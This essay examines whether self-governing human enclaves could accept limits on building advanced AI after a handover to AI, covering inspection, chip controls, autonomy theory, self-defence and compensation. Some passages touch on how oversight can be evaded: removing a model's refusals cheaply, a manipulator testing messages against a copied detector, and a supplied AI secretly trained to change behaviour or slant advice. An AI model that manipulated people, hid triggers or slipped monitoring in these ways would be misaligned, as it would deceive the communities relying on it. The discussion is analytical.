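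METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates what inspection can be like when the host cooperates. METR had a high level of access, but much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic remained quite uncertain. Anthropic also removed from the public report most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. An enclave might want the same protection for its work, and its neighbours would then have to trust the inspectors' conclusions without seeing the main evidence.

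### Restricting research and publication

A cap on computing becomes less effective as better methods let people build equally capable AI with less computing, so Scher and colleagues would restrict research into such methods. They write that they aren't excited about this, but that if efficiency triples each year, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be enough to build dangerous AI. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

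The draft covers research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, training across scattered sites, and better AI chips. Officials would class each topic as prohibited or as controlled, meaning researchers may work on it under supervision. Countries would have to stop people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis would stay unrestricted, provided it didn't advance AI's general abilities.

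The checks focus on people because inspectors can't measure ideas or see them by satellite. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics or now worked on something close to them, track where these researchers were employed, and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

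They also estimate that between a few million and tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI. At that rate, an enclave of 10,000 would have perhaps ten to fifty such people, and inspectors could get to know them all. A community founded by former AI researchers would have many more, and inspectors would pay particular attention to it.

A small group could easily evade the restriction by working in private and publishing nothing. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice large secret projects, but acknowledge that an alternative approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. The restriction would probably be better at slowing research in general, by cutting researchers off from conferences, journals and students, than at stopping a small, determined group.

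### Copies the enclave already has

All these limits mainly cover what people build after the rule begins. But anyone can already download the weights of some powerful models, and an enclave's founders could bring copies with them. Scher and colleagues say that preventing people from using such models isn't feasible. For these models, their draft is meant only to prevent large changes, so it has a separate limit for further training.

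Deletion is hard to prove. Someone can hand over a drive and let an inspector wipe it, but that doesn't show whether there is another copy on a second drive in a cellar. The enclave's government may sincerely believe that no copies remain and still be wrong.

Limiting chips helps because a model's weights can't be used without a computer to run them, but the MIRI draft would allow unmonitored clusters of 16 H100s, which is enough to run a model that the draft would not let anyone train. DeepSeek-V3, which anyone can download, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the draft's limit. Its weights fill roughly 700 gigabytes, and 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory between them. Such a cluster could also reach the draft's limit on further training in about ten weeks, and small changes, such as removing a model's refusals, take far less computing.

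DeepSeek-V3 is weak by the standards of late 2026, so copies of it don't matter much, but the models people could copy at the time of a handover might be advanced AI. Scher and colleagues warn that once someone has trained an AI that is dangerous just to run, governments have to control its use as well as its training, which is much more intrusive. Old models can also become more useful when people find better ways of prompting them. An enclave's limit would be easiest to check if the agreement came before anyone released the weights of an advanced AI. After that, the civilisation could offer to supply better AI in exchange for the old copies. Most people would then have little reason to keep a copy, but the offer would not reassure anyone about those who did.

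### What each method can see of ordinary life

An enclave could accept the same limit under very different kinds of supervision. The table compares what each kind reveals about people who aren't building AI.

| Method | What it has to see | What else it may reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visiting human inspectors | Chip sites, records, some researchers | The homes and workplaces they search | They miss what happens between visits |
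| Cameras and meters at declared sites | Who enters, and how much power the chips use | Little outside the site | They can't find hidden chips |
| Chips that count their own operations | The amount of computing | When people use their computers, and how heavily | The count doesn't show the purpose |
| Chips that report what they are running | Programs and data | Letters, medical records and anything else that AI handles | Older chips lack the mechanism |
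| A warden AI | Anything that might be AI research | Potentially every conversation | The inhabitants may be unable to check its judgement |

Tamper-evident chips, which show when someone has interfered with them, would make many inspection visits unnecessary. But Scher and colleagues think making them secure enough against a capable state would take two to five years, so their draft starts with inspectors on site. Some versions would also let outsiders switch the chips off. A chip that only counts operations protects privacy fairly well, but the count becomes less useful as methods improve, because the same number of operations could then produce a much more capable system. Inspectors would then want to know more about what the chip was doing.

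A warden AI such as kh's could monitor everything in an enclave without ever repeating any of it. A human inspector would hear much less, but might repeat it to colleagues, superiors or friends. People in the enclave might therefore have more privacy from their neighbours under a warden, even though they could keep nothing secret from the warden itself. Whether they would still be free is a separate question, because freedom involves more than privacy.

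Nuclear inspection doesn't normally reach this far into daily life. A state can teach nuclear physics to every teenager, because a student who understands how a bomb works still can't build one without enriched uranium. AI depends on electricity, computers, mathematics and written text, which people also use for many other purposes. When better methods allow a given system to run on fewer chips, more of what remains to be controlled is knowledge.

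A 1946 American law made information about atomic weapons secret by default, including ideas that private citizens came up with themselves, and the United States treated strong encryption as a military export until 1996. Those rules didn't affect most schools and workshops, but a limit on advanced AI might. A school in an enclave could hardly teach modern computing without covering the mathematics behind training an AI, and a teacher who asked a gifted class to make a small model learn faster might be teaching prohibited research. A repair shop that connected old graphics cards could create an undeclared cluster. Inspectors would also want to know if two friends worked out a better training method in conversation, even without using a computer.

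The enclave could lessen this by accepting fewer chips. If it had only simple computers of its own and relied on supplied AI for the rest, its people could study and discuss AI much more freely, since they would have little computing power to test their ideas. A community that wanted to keep more powerful machines would have to let outsiders monitor their use more closely.

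## Would the limit empty the enclave's autonomy of substance?

An enclave under a development limit could elect a parliament, write its own laws and raise its children as it liked, while outsiders decided how many chips it could own. Some people would call that autonomy and others would call it a sham, partly because they mean different things by "autonomy". It can mean self-government in internal affairs, a wide enough range of ways to live, or freedom from domination, meaning that nobody has the power to interfere at will.

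### Self-government in internal affairs

In *National Self-Determination*, the philosophers Margalit and Raz (1990) describe the value of self-government as the value of leaving political power over a group to the group. Åland comes fairly close to this kind of self-government without an army or a foreign policy. A development limit would take defence and part of science and industry away from the enclave's parliament, but could leave it marriage, land, crime, taxes and most of schooling.

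How much power the parliament later lost would depend on who interpreted the limit. If only the surrounding civilisation could decide what counted as AI research, it could extend its control to classrooms and repair shops without changing the agreement. Rost describes three ways an AI authority with a narrow mandate might expand its powers. Legislatures may give it new subjects because it handled the old ones well. It may overstep its powers in a crisis and win approval afterwards because the intervention worked. It could also find reasons to regulate electricity or medicine, because those subjects overlap with AI.

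Rost suggests a different remedy for each: a constitution that makes powers hard to transfer, crisis rules agreed in advance, and an independent body to decide where the mandate ends. An enclave would particularly need the independent body, because there is no clear line between AI research and ordinary mathematics. With a narrow limit and a neutral interpreter, the enclave could keep most of its self-government.

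### A wide enough range of ways to live

Joseph Raz's theory of autonomy, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), is about individuals. For Raz, an autonomous person is partly the author of their own life. In *Taking Raz Seriously*, Penner lists Raz's three conditions for autonomy: the capacity to run one's life, enough significant options to choose from, and independence, meaning freedom from coercion and manipulation.

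Raz illustrates the need for options with two imaginary people. A man trapped in a pit has enough food, but can decide only things like when to eat, sleep or scratch his ear. A woman shares a small island with a fierce animal that hunts her, so everything she does is an effort to stay alive. Raz thinks neither is autonomous, because the man has only trivial choices and the woman has only desperate ones.

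People led varied lives before computers existed, so a ban on developing AI wouldn't reduce a community to the trivial choices of the man in the pit. An enclave that tried to keep up with a much stronger neighbour might be closer to the woman on the island, because its schools and factories would all serve its defence.

A limit would close some careers, and a strict one might shorten lives by keeping out good medicine. But a limit could also preserve some ways of living. *Autonomy and Options* argues that a setting that supports autonomy is conservative in some ways, which is in tension with eagerly welcoming technological change. Someone who spends twenty years learning to translate or design bridges needs the occupation to last, and it might last in an enclave without advanced AI.

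Raz also held that autonomy is valuable only in pursuit of the good, so removing bad options takes away nothing of value. If building dangerous AI is a bad option, the same would be true of banning it. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* considers this claim too strong, and *Autonomy and Options* argues that some people need access to options that are immoral in some respects. In any case, a researcher who builds a powerful system to cure a disease is doing something worthwhile that also endangers others. The ban seems to take something valuable from that researcher, so the question is whether the danger justifies the loss.

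Counting options can also understate the loss. In a passage Penner quotes, Raz notes that we can harm people by frustrating projects they have already taken up, even if we leave them plenty of alternatives. Closing one career among thousands matters a great deal to someone who moved to the enclave to pursue it, even if it hardly affects most residents.

### Freedom from domination

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit wrote that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other could make. Interference is arbitrary if the people subject to it have no control over it. A slave whose kind master never gives orders is therefore still dominated. *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes a later image of Pettit's, in which freedom needs open doors and also "no doorkeeper who can close a door" more or less with impunity.

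Pettit (2016), in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, extends this to whole peoples, arguing that they should be free from domination by other states, international agencies and multinational companies. Elsewhere he proposes judging relations between peoples by whether they can talk frankly to each other without fear or deference. An enclave's envoy would presumably be afraid to talk frankly to a civilisation that could switch off the enclave's hospitals.

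According to *The Domination of States*, Pettit grants this claim only to states that represent their people. The paper argues against him that anyone who dominates a state also dominates the people in it. The disagreement matters for an enclave run by an unelected body, such as a religious council. The civilisation might cite the lack of elections as a reason to control the enclave, but if the paper is right, both the council and the civilisation would then dominate the inhabitants.

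Young (2005) argues in *Self-determination as non-domination* that the United States dominates Mexico, even though it seldom interferes in Mexican government, because its decisions constrain what Mexico can do. Leaving a people alone is therefore not enough to avoid dominating them. In her model, anyone whom a people's actions may harm, including its neighbours, can claim a say in those actions through a joint body. All sides have equal status in that body, and weak members receive the support they need to take part.

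By Young's standard, a limit would be domination if the civilisation imposed it, but might not be if a joint body set it. The enclave could use the same body to object to the civilisation's AI, which is probably the larger danger to the enclave. A civilisation that wanted a say over the enclave's AI but refused to discuss its own would not meet the standard.

But equal votes wouldn't give the two sides equal ability. Rost points out that a formal power to override a decision achieves little if the people who hold it can't use it in practice. The enclave's delegates might end up approving whatever their cleverer colleagues propose. Rost concludes that Pettit's theory assumes minds of roughly comparable ability, and that philosophers need new theory to say what contesting a decision means when abilities differ greatly. Of the three kinds of autonomy, freedom from domination is the hardest to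 reconcile with a limit.

### The argument that the limit defeats itself

Someone who left to be independent might object to any development limit as follows:

1. The enclave exists so that its members need not depend on the goodwill of AI successors.
2. A development limit makes them depend on it.
3. So an enclave that accepts a limit fails at what it was for.

The claim about the enclave's purpose is true of some enclaves. People who left to farm by hand wanted a way of life, and a powerful neighbour may trouble them no more than it troubles the citizens of many small countries. Others can accept that the civilisation could destroy their town, as long as they don't need its permission to run a hospital.

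The claim that the limit creates the dependence is more doubtful. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that even a superintelligence devoted to human welfare would dominate people, much as kind owners dominate their pets. Citizens can check a government because they can overthrow it, but they couldn't overthrow a superintelligence. Sparrow takes this as a reason to reconsider AI research. After a handover it is too late for that, and his argument implies that the civilisation dominates the enclave whatever the enclave agrees to. Rost reaches a similar conclusion. Republicans usually respond to domination by reforming the institution responsible, but no reform removes a gap in ability. If so, refusing the limit would leave the enclave about as dependent as before.

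A limit could still deepen the dependence in two ways. First, it could stop the enclave from closing the gap. The enclave's best chance to do that comes soon after a handover, so the limit would reduce its independence most in the years when the neighbours have the best reason to want a limit. Later, the limit would reduce its independence much less, and the neighbours would have less need of it.

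The other is to make interference easier. To coerce an enclave that runs its own systems, the civilisation might have to send machines across the border, which its own factions could notice and oppose. With an off switch, it could shut down the enclave's systems in a second and pass this off as maintenance. Pettit treats domination as a matter of degree, so this difference matters even if the civilisation would win any war. Laborde and Miriam Ronzoni add in *What is a Free State?* that unchecked global power lets bodies other than states dominate a state. An AI supplier could be one of them. A rule against building AI is therefore easier to defend than the same rule combined with an off switch that outsiders control.

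In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) replies to Sparrow that domination isn't always bad. He imagines a future humanity, corrupted by luxury, that decides to attack every alien civilisation that might rival it. An AI able to stop the attack would dominate humanity, but Luck thinks this would be better than nobody being able to stop it. He thinks people should want a great deal of freedom, but not so much that nobody could stop them for the right reasons.

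This depends on the AI being the right kind of agent, and Luck says he isn't particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be. People who joined an enclave to avoid relying on that have little reason to change their minds. But his example gives their neighbours a reason to keep some power to intervene.

The LessWrong post *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that weaker minds can still make their own decisions in a world run by a superintelligence, just as physics governs every detail of human life without coercing anyone. But an AI civilisation could change how it treats the enclave, while the laws of physics stay the same. The post is more persuasive about daily life. If the civilisation leaves people alone, they choose their own work, friends and beliefs, and that is worth having even without Pettit's kind of freedom. The post still counts lasting powerlessness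 as a serious loss, because people with only a tiny share of the universe's resources could never grow as capable as the minds in charge.

### Limits that other self-governing peoples accept

Another reply to the self-defeat argument is that no community may do whatever it likes when others are at risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* notes that autonomy is fundamental to John Stuart Mill's liberalism, yet Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) allows society to use force to prevent harm to others.

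Mill's discussion of poisons comes closest to the case of AI. If people bought poison only to commit murder, he wrote, a ban would be right. Because poison also has innocent uses, he preferred to have the seller record the buyer's name, the amount and the stated purpose. The same reasoning supports registering most AI projects instead of banning them. It also supports preventing systems that could cause a catastrophe. A register deters poisoners because the police can consult it after a death, but an engineered pathogen might leave few people alive to investigate.

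Margalit and Raz put a similar condition on independence. A new state must avoid gravely damaging the just interests of other countries, for example by demilitarising certain regions. This condition doesn't protect unjust economic gains, so the civilisation could ask for safety from attack but not for a limit meant to keep the enclave buying its AI. They also consider the group's motives. Katanga, the mining province that broke away from Congo in 1960, could not claim self-determination to keep control of its uranium. An enclave that seceded to free a profitable AI company from safety rules would fail the same test.

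International law allows the enclave more autonomy. The two main human rights covenants of 1966 declare that all peoples have the right of self-determination, though *The Paradoxes of National Self-Determination* argues that this can't give every national group a right to secede unilaterally. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that no rule limits a sovereign state's armaments unless the state has accepted it. The 1969 Vienna Convention voids any treaty obtained by an unlawful threat or use of force. The UN Security Council can still impose limits, as it did in 1991 when it required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons. So if these rules survived a handover, an enclave that counted as a state could agree to a limit, but its neighbour could not lawfully extort one.

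A limit is therefore compatible with self-government, but these arguments don't justify a one-sided limit. Mill's principle and the ban on aggression apply to everybody, yet the civilisation would keep its own AI. It might say that its systems are safer, but it would need evidence. If its only answer were that nobody could make it stop, that would explain why the two sides are treated unequally but wouldn't justify it.

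### Too weak to threaten, too weak to protect

An AI strong enough to defend an enclave against the civilisation may also be strong enough to attack the civilisation. If so, a limit that stops the AI from being a threat would also leave the enclave defenceless. None of these philosophers discusses this difficulty.

An example with invented numbers shows when this is true. Suppose the civilisation has a strength of 1,000, which it can use for attack or defence. The amount of attack that one unit of defence can stop varies.

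| Units of attack that one unit of defence stops | Strength above which the enclave can hold off the civilisation | Strength above which the enclave can overcome the civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 100 |

When defence takes few resources, as in the top row, an enclave with a strength of between 100 and 10,000 is safe from the civilisation and no danger to it. A cap anywhere in that range would suit both sides. When attack takes few resources, the enclave becomes dangerous to the civilisation at a strength of 100 but isn't safe from it until 10,000. Between those strengths, each could destroy the other, and both would have to rely on threats.

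Defence that takes far fewer resources than attack could therefore solve the problem in principle, as Jervis's work on the security dilemma would suggest, but the enclave also has to be strong enough to use it. With a strength of 1, it would need each unit of defence to stop 1,000 units of attack. Encryption does far better than that. Each binary digit added to a key doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try, and adds very little computation for the owner. If the key is random, secret, as long as the message and used only once, no amount of intelligence can recover the message from the coded text. But a robot could still enter the building and take the key. Good software defences could protect the enclave's records and hospitals from hackers, but they would not protect its land.

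The enclave could instead try to make conquest unprofitable. By the earlier figures, a small territory receives less than a hundred-trillionth of the energy available to a civilisation that has most of the Sun's output. If the civilisation wanted only energy, it would lose by attacking an enclave that could destroy more than that in return. Such an enclave could deter an attack without coming close to threatening the civilisation's survival. But for a territory the size of Lebanon, that share is about a tenth of the energy the whole world uses today, and a weapon that could do so much damage could kill huge numbers of people in other enclaves. The civilisation might also attack out of fear, or destroy the weapon before anyone could use it.

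An enclave probably couldn't defend its land against a united, mature civilisation with or without a limit, so it would give up less protection by accepting one than the dilemma suggests. This doesn't hold in the early years, or when the civilisation is divided and a modest defence might hold out until help came.

### What a modest AI of one's own would give

An AI too weak to defend the enclave's territory could still be useful, for example as an adviser. A community negotiating with the civilisation would be unwise to take all its advice from the civilisation's AI. A less capable adviser can help where checking an answer is easier than finding it. A simple program can check a proof it couldn't have found, for instance, though political advice is harder to check. Rost distinguishes reasoning that people can't follow because they lack the tools from reasoning that no human mind could follow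 even with full access. The enclave's own AI might supply the missing tools, but it couldn't make the second kind of reasoning understandable to people.

It could also look for manipulation. Suppose it notices one attempt in five. If the attempts are independent, its chance of missing twenty in a row is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. It would very probably expose a supplier that manipulated people regularly, but it would probably miss a single attempt before a decisive vote.

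That calculation assumes the manipulator can't practise on the detector. With a copy, it could test messages privately until some passed, and the detector would then catch nothing. The enclave would therefore have to keep its detector secret, which conflicts with more intrusive inspection. Inspectors might agree to confirm the system's size and computing use without copying it.

Supplied AI might deliver better scientific results sooner, but an enclave with its own system could choose its own questions, including whether the supplied systems behave as promised and whether the reasons for the limit still hold. Some residents would also enjoy finding things out. All these benefits favour a cap that allows the enclave a moderately capable AI over a rule that allows only supplied AI.

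### What each kind of dissenter loses

People who reject AI would lose the least from a limit. The Old Order Amish refuse on principle to use force and live under an American government that could overpower them at any time, so they are hardly free from domination in Pettit's sense. But they run their own churches and most of their own schools, and decide which machines to accept. An AI-free enclave could live much the same way, and a limit would mainly matter to members who later changed their minds about AI.

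For people who want advanced AI under human control, the limit may destroy the project they left wider society to pursue. They could keep their parliament and choose from thousands of other careers, so they might do well on the first two kinds of autonomy and still have no reason to stay. Raz's remark about frustrated projects applies fully to them. A permanent cap below advanced AI would rule out their project for good, whereas a ban only on self-improving AI would leave them some of the work, and a temporary limit would let them study small systems while they waited.

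People who object only to rule by AI are an intermediate case. They can't escape the civilisation's power, but power is different from authority. A bear, for example, can overpower a hiker without governing them. People with this objection could therefore accept a limit they had negotiated, especially if a neutral body interpreted it, without conceding that the AI systems had any right to rule.

### Whether a people may give up its own defence

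Thomas Hobbes thought nobody could sign away the right to defend themselves against force. "A covenant not to defend myself from force, by force, is always void," he wrote in *Leviathan* (1651). People make agreements for their own good, and he couldn't see what good anyone would get from promising not to resist being killed.

Hobbes thought people could give up most freedoms in return for a ruler's protection, including private judgement about what their defence required, but not the right to resist an attack. He thought they owed obedience only as long as the ruler could protect them. By that reasoning, an enclave may give up an AI weapon but not that right. Its promise to do without the weapon lapses if the civilisation stops protecting it, though by then it might have no means to resist.

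Relying on Hobbes creates other problems for the enclave. He based the social contract on the rough equality of human beings, any of whom can kill any other, if only while the other is asleep. He thought that irresistible power carries the right to rule, and gave God as his example. He also held that promises made out of fear could bind, whereas the Vienna Convention voids treaties made under unlawful threats.

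Current law treats self-defence much as Hobbes's distinction would suggest. The UN Charter calls it an "inherent right", yet states regularly renounce particular weapons. An enclave's promise not to build advanced AI resembles an ordinary arms treaty if the enclave has other defences, but comes much closer to the kind of promise Hobbes considered void if AI is the only thing that could protect it.

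A pacifist who refuses to fight risks their own life, but a government that disarms also risks the lives of people who voted against it. Margalit and Raz argue that a decision to become independent needs an overwhelming and lasting majority because it is hard to reverse. A decision to give up advanced AI for good seems to need a majority at least as large and lasting.

Even a unanimous vote wouldn't include people born later. In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead within about 19 years, and concluded that every law and constitution should expire after that time. Madison replied that later generations benefit from what earlier ones do for them, and that regular expiry would bring periods without settled law.

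Longer lives slow the turnover of voters. In a stable population where everyone votes from 18 and dies at 85, half of the original voters would be dead after about 34 years. If AI medicine extended life to 500 years, it would take about 240 years for half of them to die, and the founders' children might spend two centuries in the minority. Founders who built advanced AI would also bind their descendants, perhaps more tightly, since nobody can vote away a system that has taken control.

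The founders' consent matters less if the limit exists because the AI could kill other people. Their grandchildren would have no more right than anyone else to build such a system, even if the founders had refused to sign. But if the founders accepted the limit as part of a bargain, perhaps to obtain land or calm a nervous neighbour, their grandchildren would have a strong claim to renegotiate it once they were the majority.

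## Could guarantees, compensation or AI supplied from outside make up for what is given up?

An enclave that gives up advanced AI does so largely for other people's safety, so it can reasonably ask for something in return. Under Nozick's principle of compensation (*Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, chapters 4 and 5), people who forbid an activity that only might harm them must compensate those whom the ban puts at a disadvantage.

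Nozick's main example is a driver with epilepsy. He might drive all his life without hurting anyone, but other people want him off the road in case he has a seizure. If they ban him from driving in a society that depends on cars, he has to pay for taxis or a chauffeur. Nozick thinks they may ban him only if they compensate him. They owe him only the extra expense, because a car would have cost him money too. If taxis cost $6,000 a year and a car would have cost $4,000, they owe him $2,000.

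But you owe nothing to someone you stop from playing Russian roulette on you, or to a manufacturer who wants to use an unusually dangerous process near your home. Nozick first suggests that driving is different because almost everyone does it. But everyone has fun too, and Russian roulette could count as a dangerous way of having it, so he asks instead whether a ban leaves someone worse off than people normally are. The ban does not do this to the manufacturer, who can still earn a living by other methods.

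In a world without advanced AI, a community that wanted to build it would be like the manufacturer. After a handover, the enclave's neighbours all have advanced AI, and the enclave is more like someone without a car in a city built for driving. The surrounding civilisation's use of AI therefore strengthens the enclave's claim to compensation. But an enclave that started a project only to be paid for stopping would have no such claim. Nozick compares such deals to blackmail, because the buyer would be just as well off if the seller didn't exist.

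### Giving up self-protection

Nozick uses the principle to argue that a minimal state could arise without violating anyone's rights. He imagines people without a government hiring agencies to protect them, until one agency dominates the area. A few independents still catch and punish wrongdoers themselves. The agency considers their methods unreliable and forbids them to punish its clients, which leaves the independents unable to deter those clients from wronging them. Nozick concludes that the clients must compensate the independents, and that the cheapest way is usually to protect them, at a reduced price if necessary. The protection only has to cover wrongs by the agency's clients.

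An enclave that couldn't build a defensive AI would be in much the same position as Nozick's independents. By his reasoning, the civilisation would have to protect it from the civilisation's own members. But nobody protects the independents from the agency itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* adds that the agency has no competitors to keep its prices down or its service good.

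Critics have also attacked the principle itself. Nozick considers the objection that if you have a right to forbid something, you owe nothing for forbidding it, and if you have no such right, you shouldn't forbid it at all. He replies that the right to forbid may depend on paying compensation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this reduces the independents' rights to claims for payment. Elsewhere Nozick opposes letting people break others' arms and pay afterwards, partly because everyone would live in fear, yet he seems to assume that suppressing the independents causes no such fear. An enclave's residents might well fear a civilisation that could search their homes or cut off their AI whenever it was willing to pay.

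Nozick admits he has no theory of what counts as a disadvantage. Handfield, in *Nozick, prohibition, and no-fault motor insurance*, imagines an independent who loves the thrill of hunting down wrongdoers. Police protection doesn't replace the thrill, but Nozick's argument works only if she doesn't count as disadvantaged. Handfield infers that the principle compensates people for a loss according to some general standard, regardless of what the loss means to them. Former AI researchers would then get no more compensation than farmers for the same ban on developing AI.

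Handfield tentatively suggests that such a standard suits rights whose benefits are easy to replace, as a banknote is, rather than rights like freedom of movement, which is very hard to replace. He concedes that this won't satisfy someone who values the lost right in an unusual way. Independence seems much closer to freedom of movement, so a general standard of compensation would probably be inadequate for the people who care most about independence.

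Nozick also thinks that requiring compensation will prevent bad bans, because people who gain less from a ban than others lose won't be able or willing to pay enough. This protects the enclave only if someone can make the civilisation pay.

### AI as compensation

The civilisation could replace much of what an enclave's own AI would have produced by supplying medicines, machine designs and help with farming, probably of better quality. Supplying AI is the obvious form of compensation, but how independent the enclave remains would depend on where the system runs.

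| Arrangement | Who can stop it | Who can alter it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI runs on the supplier's computers | The supplier, at once | The supplier, perhaps without telling anyone |
| The AI runs on a sealed machine in the enclave | The supplier, if the machine needs a regular signal from outside | The supplier, through updates that the enclave accepts |
| The enclave holds the weights and the chips | Nobody outside, short of force, until the chips wear out | The enclave |

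An AI supplied on a machine with no outside connection might be a good compromise. The enclave could keep its hospital running during a dispute with the supplier, and the supplier could build the AI to refuse to help with AI research. But the residents would have to trust that nobody had trained it to behave differently after some future date or event. Having the model's weights wouldn't fully solve this, because people can have a complete copy of a model without understanding what it will do in a new situation.

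Honest advice from an outside AI supplier is harder to secure than reliable service. Suppose the enclave asks the supplier's AI whether to accept a new inspection clause. The AI's medical record wouldn't show whether to trust the answer, because even a supplier that slants its advice gains nothing from a sick enclave and has no reason to slant diagnoses. If honest and dishonest suppliers' AIs both diagnose illnesses correctly 99% of the time, a thousand correct diagnoses don't change the odds that the supplier is honest. The enclave can learn about the supplier's honesty only from cases where their interests differ, and these may be rare and hard to check.

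The enclave could therefore use supplied AI freely where it can test the answers, and take political advice from people, its own modest system or a rival supplier. A rival supplier helps only if its interests are different, because two companies in the same civilisation might compete for the enclave's business and still both want the limit to continue.

Some compensation could be given all at once. The civilisation could give the enclave more land, a power station, spare parts for many years or a large library of medical designs, and the enclave would keep these if relations broke down. They would become outdated, but they couldn't turn against the enclave or stop working on somebody's orders.

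### Dependence on American chips

Today's AI industry already depends on suppliers that answer to a government. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an American export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Chinese companies had been able to use advanced American chips by renting them in other countries. Anyone supplying such chips now needs a licence if they know that the data centre will provide more computing than roughly 760 H100s to companies based in China or owned from there. Data centres that work as a single system are counted together.

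The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), which issued the rule, said it was meant to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around existing restrictions. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule took effect on the day it was published, and the public has 60 days after that to comment.

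Computing was already scarce for Chinese AI companies before the rule. Shen (2026), in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*, reported in July that one of them, Moonshot, had stopped taking new subscribers to its Kimi K3 model because demand had exceeded its supply. A supplier could thus turn customers away without wishing them harm, and one that lost its rented chips abroad would presumably have to turn away more. An enclave whose supplier relied on another party for chips would depend on that party too.

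American policy has also changed direction several times in less than two years. In January 2025 the government announced worldwide licensing for advanced chips, and in May it said it would not enforce the scheme. In January 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, officials began to consider certain chip sales to China case by case instead of presuming they would refuse them. One condition was that American buyers had enough chips. In guidance that May, BIS (2026) told exporters that they still needed licences to supply Chinese-owned companies outside China. The November rule then tightened the controls further.

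A civilisation might treat a harmless enclave much better than the United States treats China, its rival, but the enclave could still lose supplies if the civilisation feared what the enclave's neighbours might do with them. The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that the chips will be passed on, though Morrison Foerster notes an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers.

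Governments have responded to this kind of dependence with "sovereign AI" programmes, which fund data centres and models at home. In 2025, Switzerland's public universities and national supercomputing centre released a model called Apertus, with its weights and training data open to anyone. They trained it in Switzerland, but on chips from the American company Nvidia. The abandoned American scheme of January 2025 would have capped Switzerland's imports of such chips. A country with its own weights and data centre can keep its AI running for years after a supplier stops selling, but it eventually has to replace the chips. A few years might be enough for an enclave to negotiate or find another supplier.

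### Access in return for restraint

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposes making such a bargain explicit. The United States and its allies would lead a group of states that commit to regulating the most advanced AI within their own borders, sharing its benefits, and keeping states outside the group from developing dangerous systems. Sharing would partly compensate members for the burden of regulation. The benefits could be cheap access to advanced models, help in adapting them, computing reserved for a country's use, training for its people, or cash. O'Keefe wants recipient countries to take the lead in defining what they need.

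An enclave would get more from this than from a simple ban, because the stronger members would also accept rules on their own AI. It could also choose its benefits. A farming community might take cash and medicine, while people who wanted AI under human command might prefer reserved computing and training.

O'Keefe worries most that a state might collect chips and model weights, then leave the agreement and keep them. He therefore wants benefits that empower recipients without helping anyone break the rules. States that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced chips and software.

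That is sensible for the group, but a supplier that can withdraw a benefit from a cheat can usually withdraw it from an honest member too. The agreement could reduce this danger by having a neutral body rule on alleged violations before any cut-off, and by exempting hospitals, water and power. It could also let the enclave keep things of little use for building AI. The civilisation would be taking a small risk to give the enclave something it could rely on.

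### Other remedies

Several independent guarantors would be better than one. Suppose each of three guarantors has a 30% chance of failing the enclave in a crisis. If they decide independently, the chance that all three fail is about 3% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), but if they always make the same decision, it is 30%. Guarantors in an AI civilisation might decide alike because they are copies of the same system or use the same adviser. Guarantors would also need lasting reasons of their own to help, which Ukraine's guarantors under the Budapest Memorandum mostly lacked.

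Reciprocal limits would restrain the civilisation as well. It could hardly give up advanced AI, but it could keep weapons away from the border, agree not to influence the enclave's elections, and open to inspection any system that deals with the enclave. Nozick discusses a suggestion by the legal scholar Charles Fried that people would agree to let each other impose ordinary risks, since each gains the same freedom. A civilisation that exposes the enclave to risks from its AI, but allows none in return, is not offering that kind of bargain. Reciprocal limits would bring the arrangement closer to one, provided the enclave could tell whether the civilisation was complying.

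Joint control of a shared AI would give the enclave a veto. Engineers can split the encryption key to a model's weights so that neither side can start the system alone. This works well for a system with a narrow job, such as interpreting the development limit, because neither side could replace it alone. But whoever houses the machine might be able to copy the weights once the system is running, so a third party should probably house it. The enclave would also lose the service whenever it used its veto, so it would be reluctant to use it if its hospitals ran on the same system.

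If a limit lapses unless both sides renew it, the civilisation must persuade the enclave that the danger remains. If it continues until both agree to end it, the enclave must persuade the civilisation, which can simply refuse. kh's bans of 100 or 1,000 years are of the first kind if nobody can extend them. Expiry does little for the enclave if it has lost the skills to build anything by then, so it would need to keep teaching the subject and experimenting with small systems.

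Distance protects an enclave without anyone having to keep a promise, but it gives less warning than one might expect. If a civilisation 1,000 light years away launches weapons at 99% of the speed of light, the enclave would see the launch after 1,000 years and the weapons would arrive about ten years later. If the weapons travelled at 90% of the speed of light, the enclave would have about 111 years of warning. Only a separation so great that the expansion of the universe prevents all contact would remove the threat. That separation would also rule out trade, medical help and rescue, and the enclave would first have to rely on the civilisation to get there.

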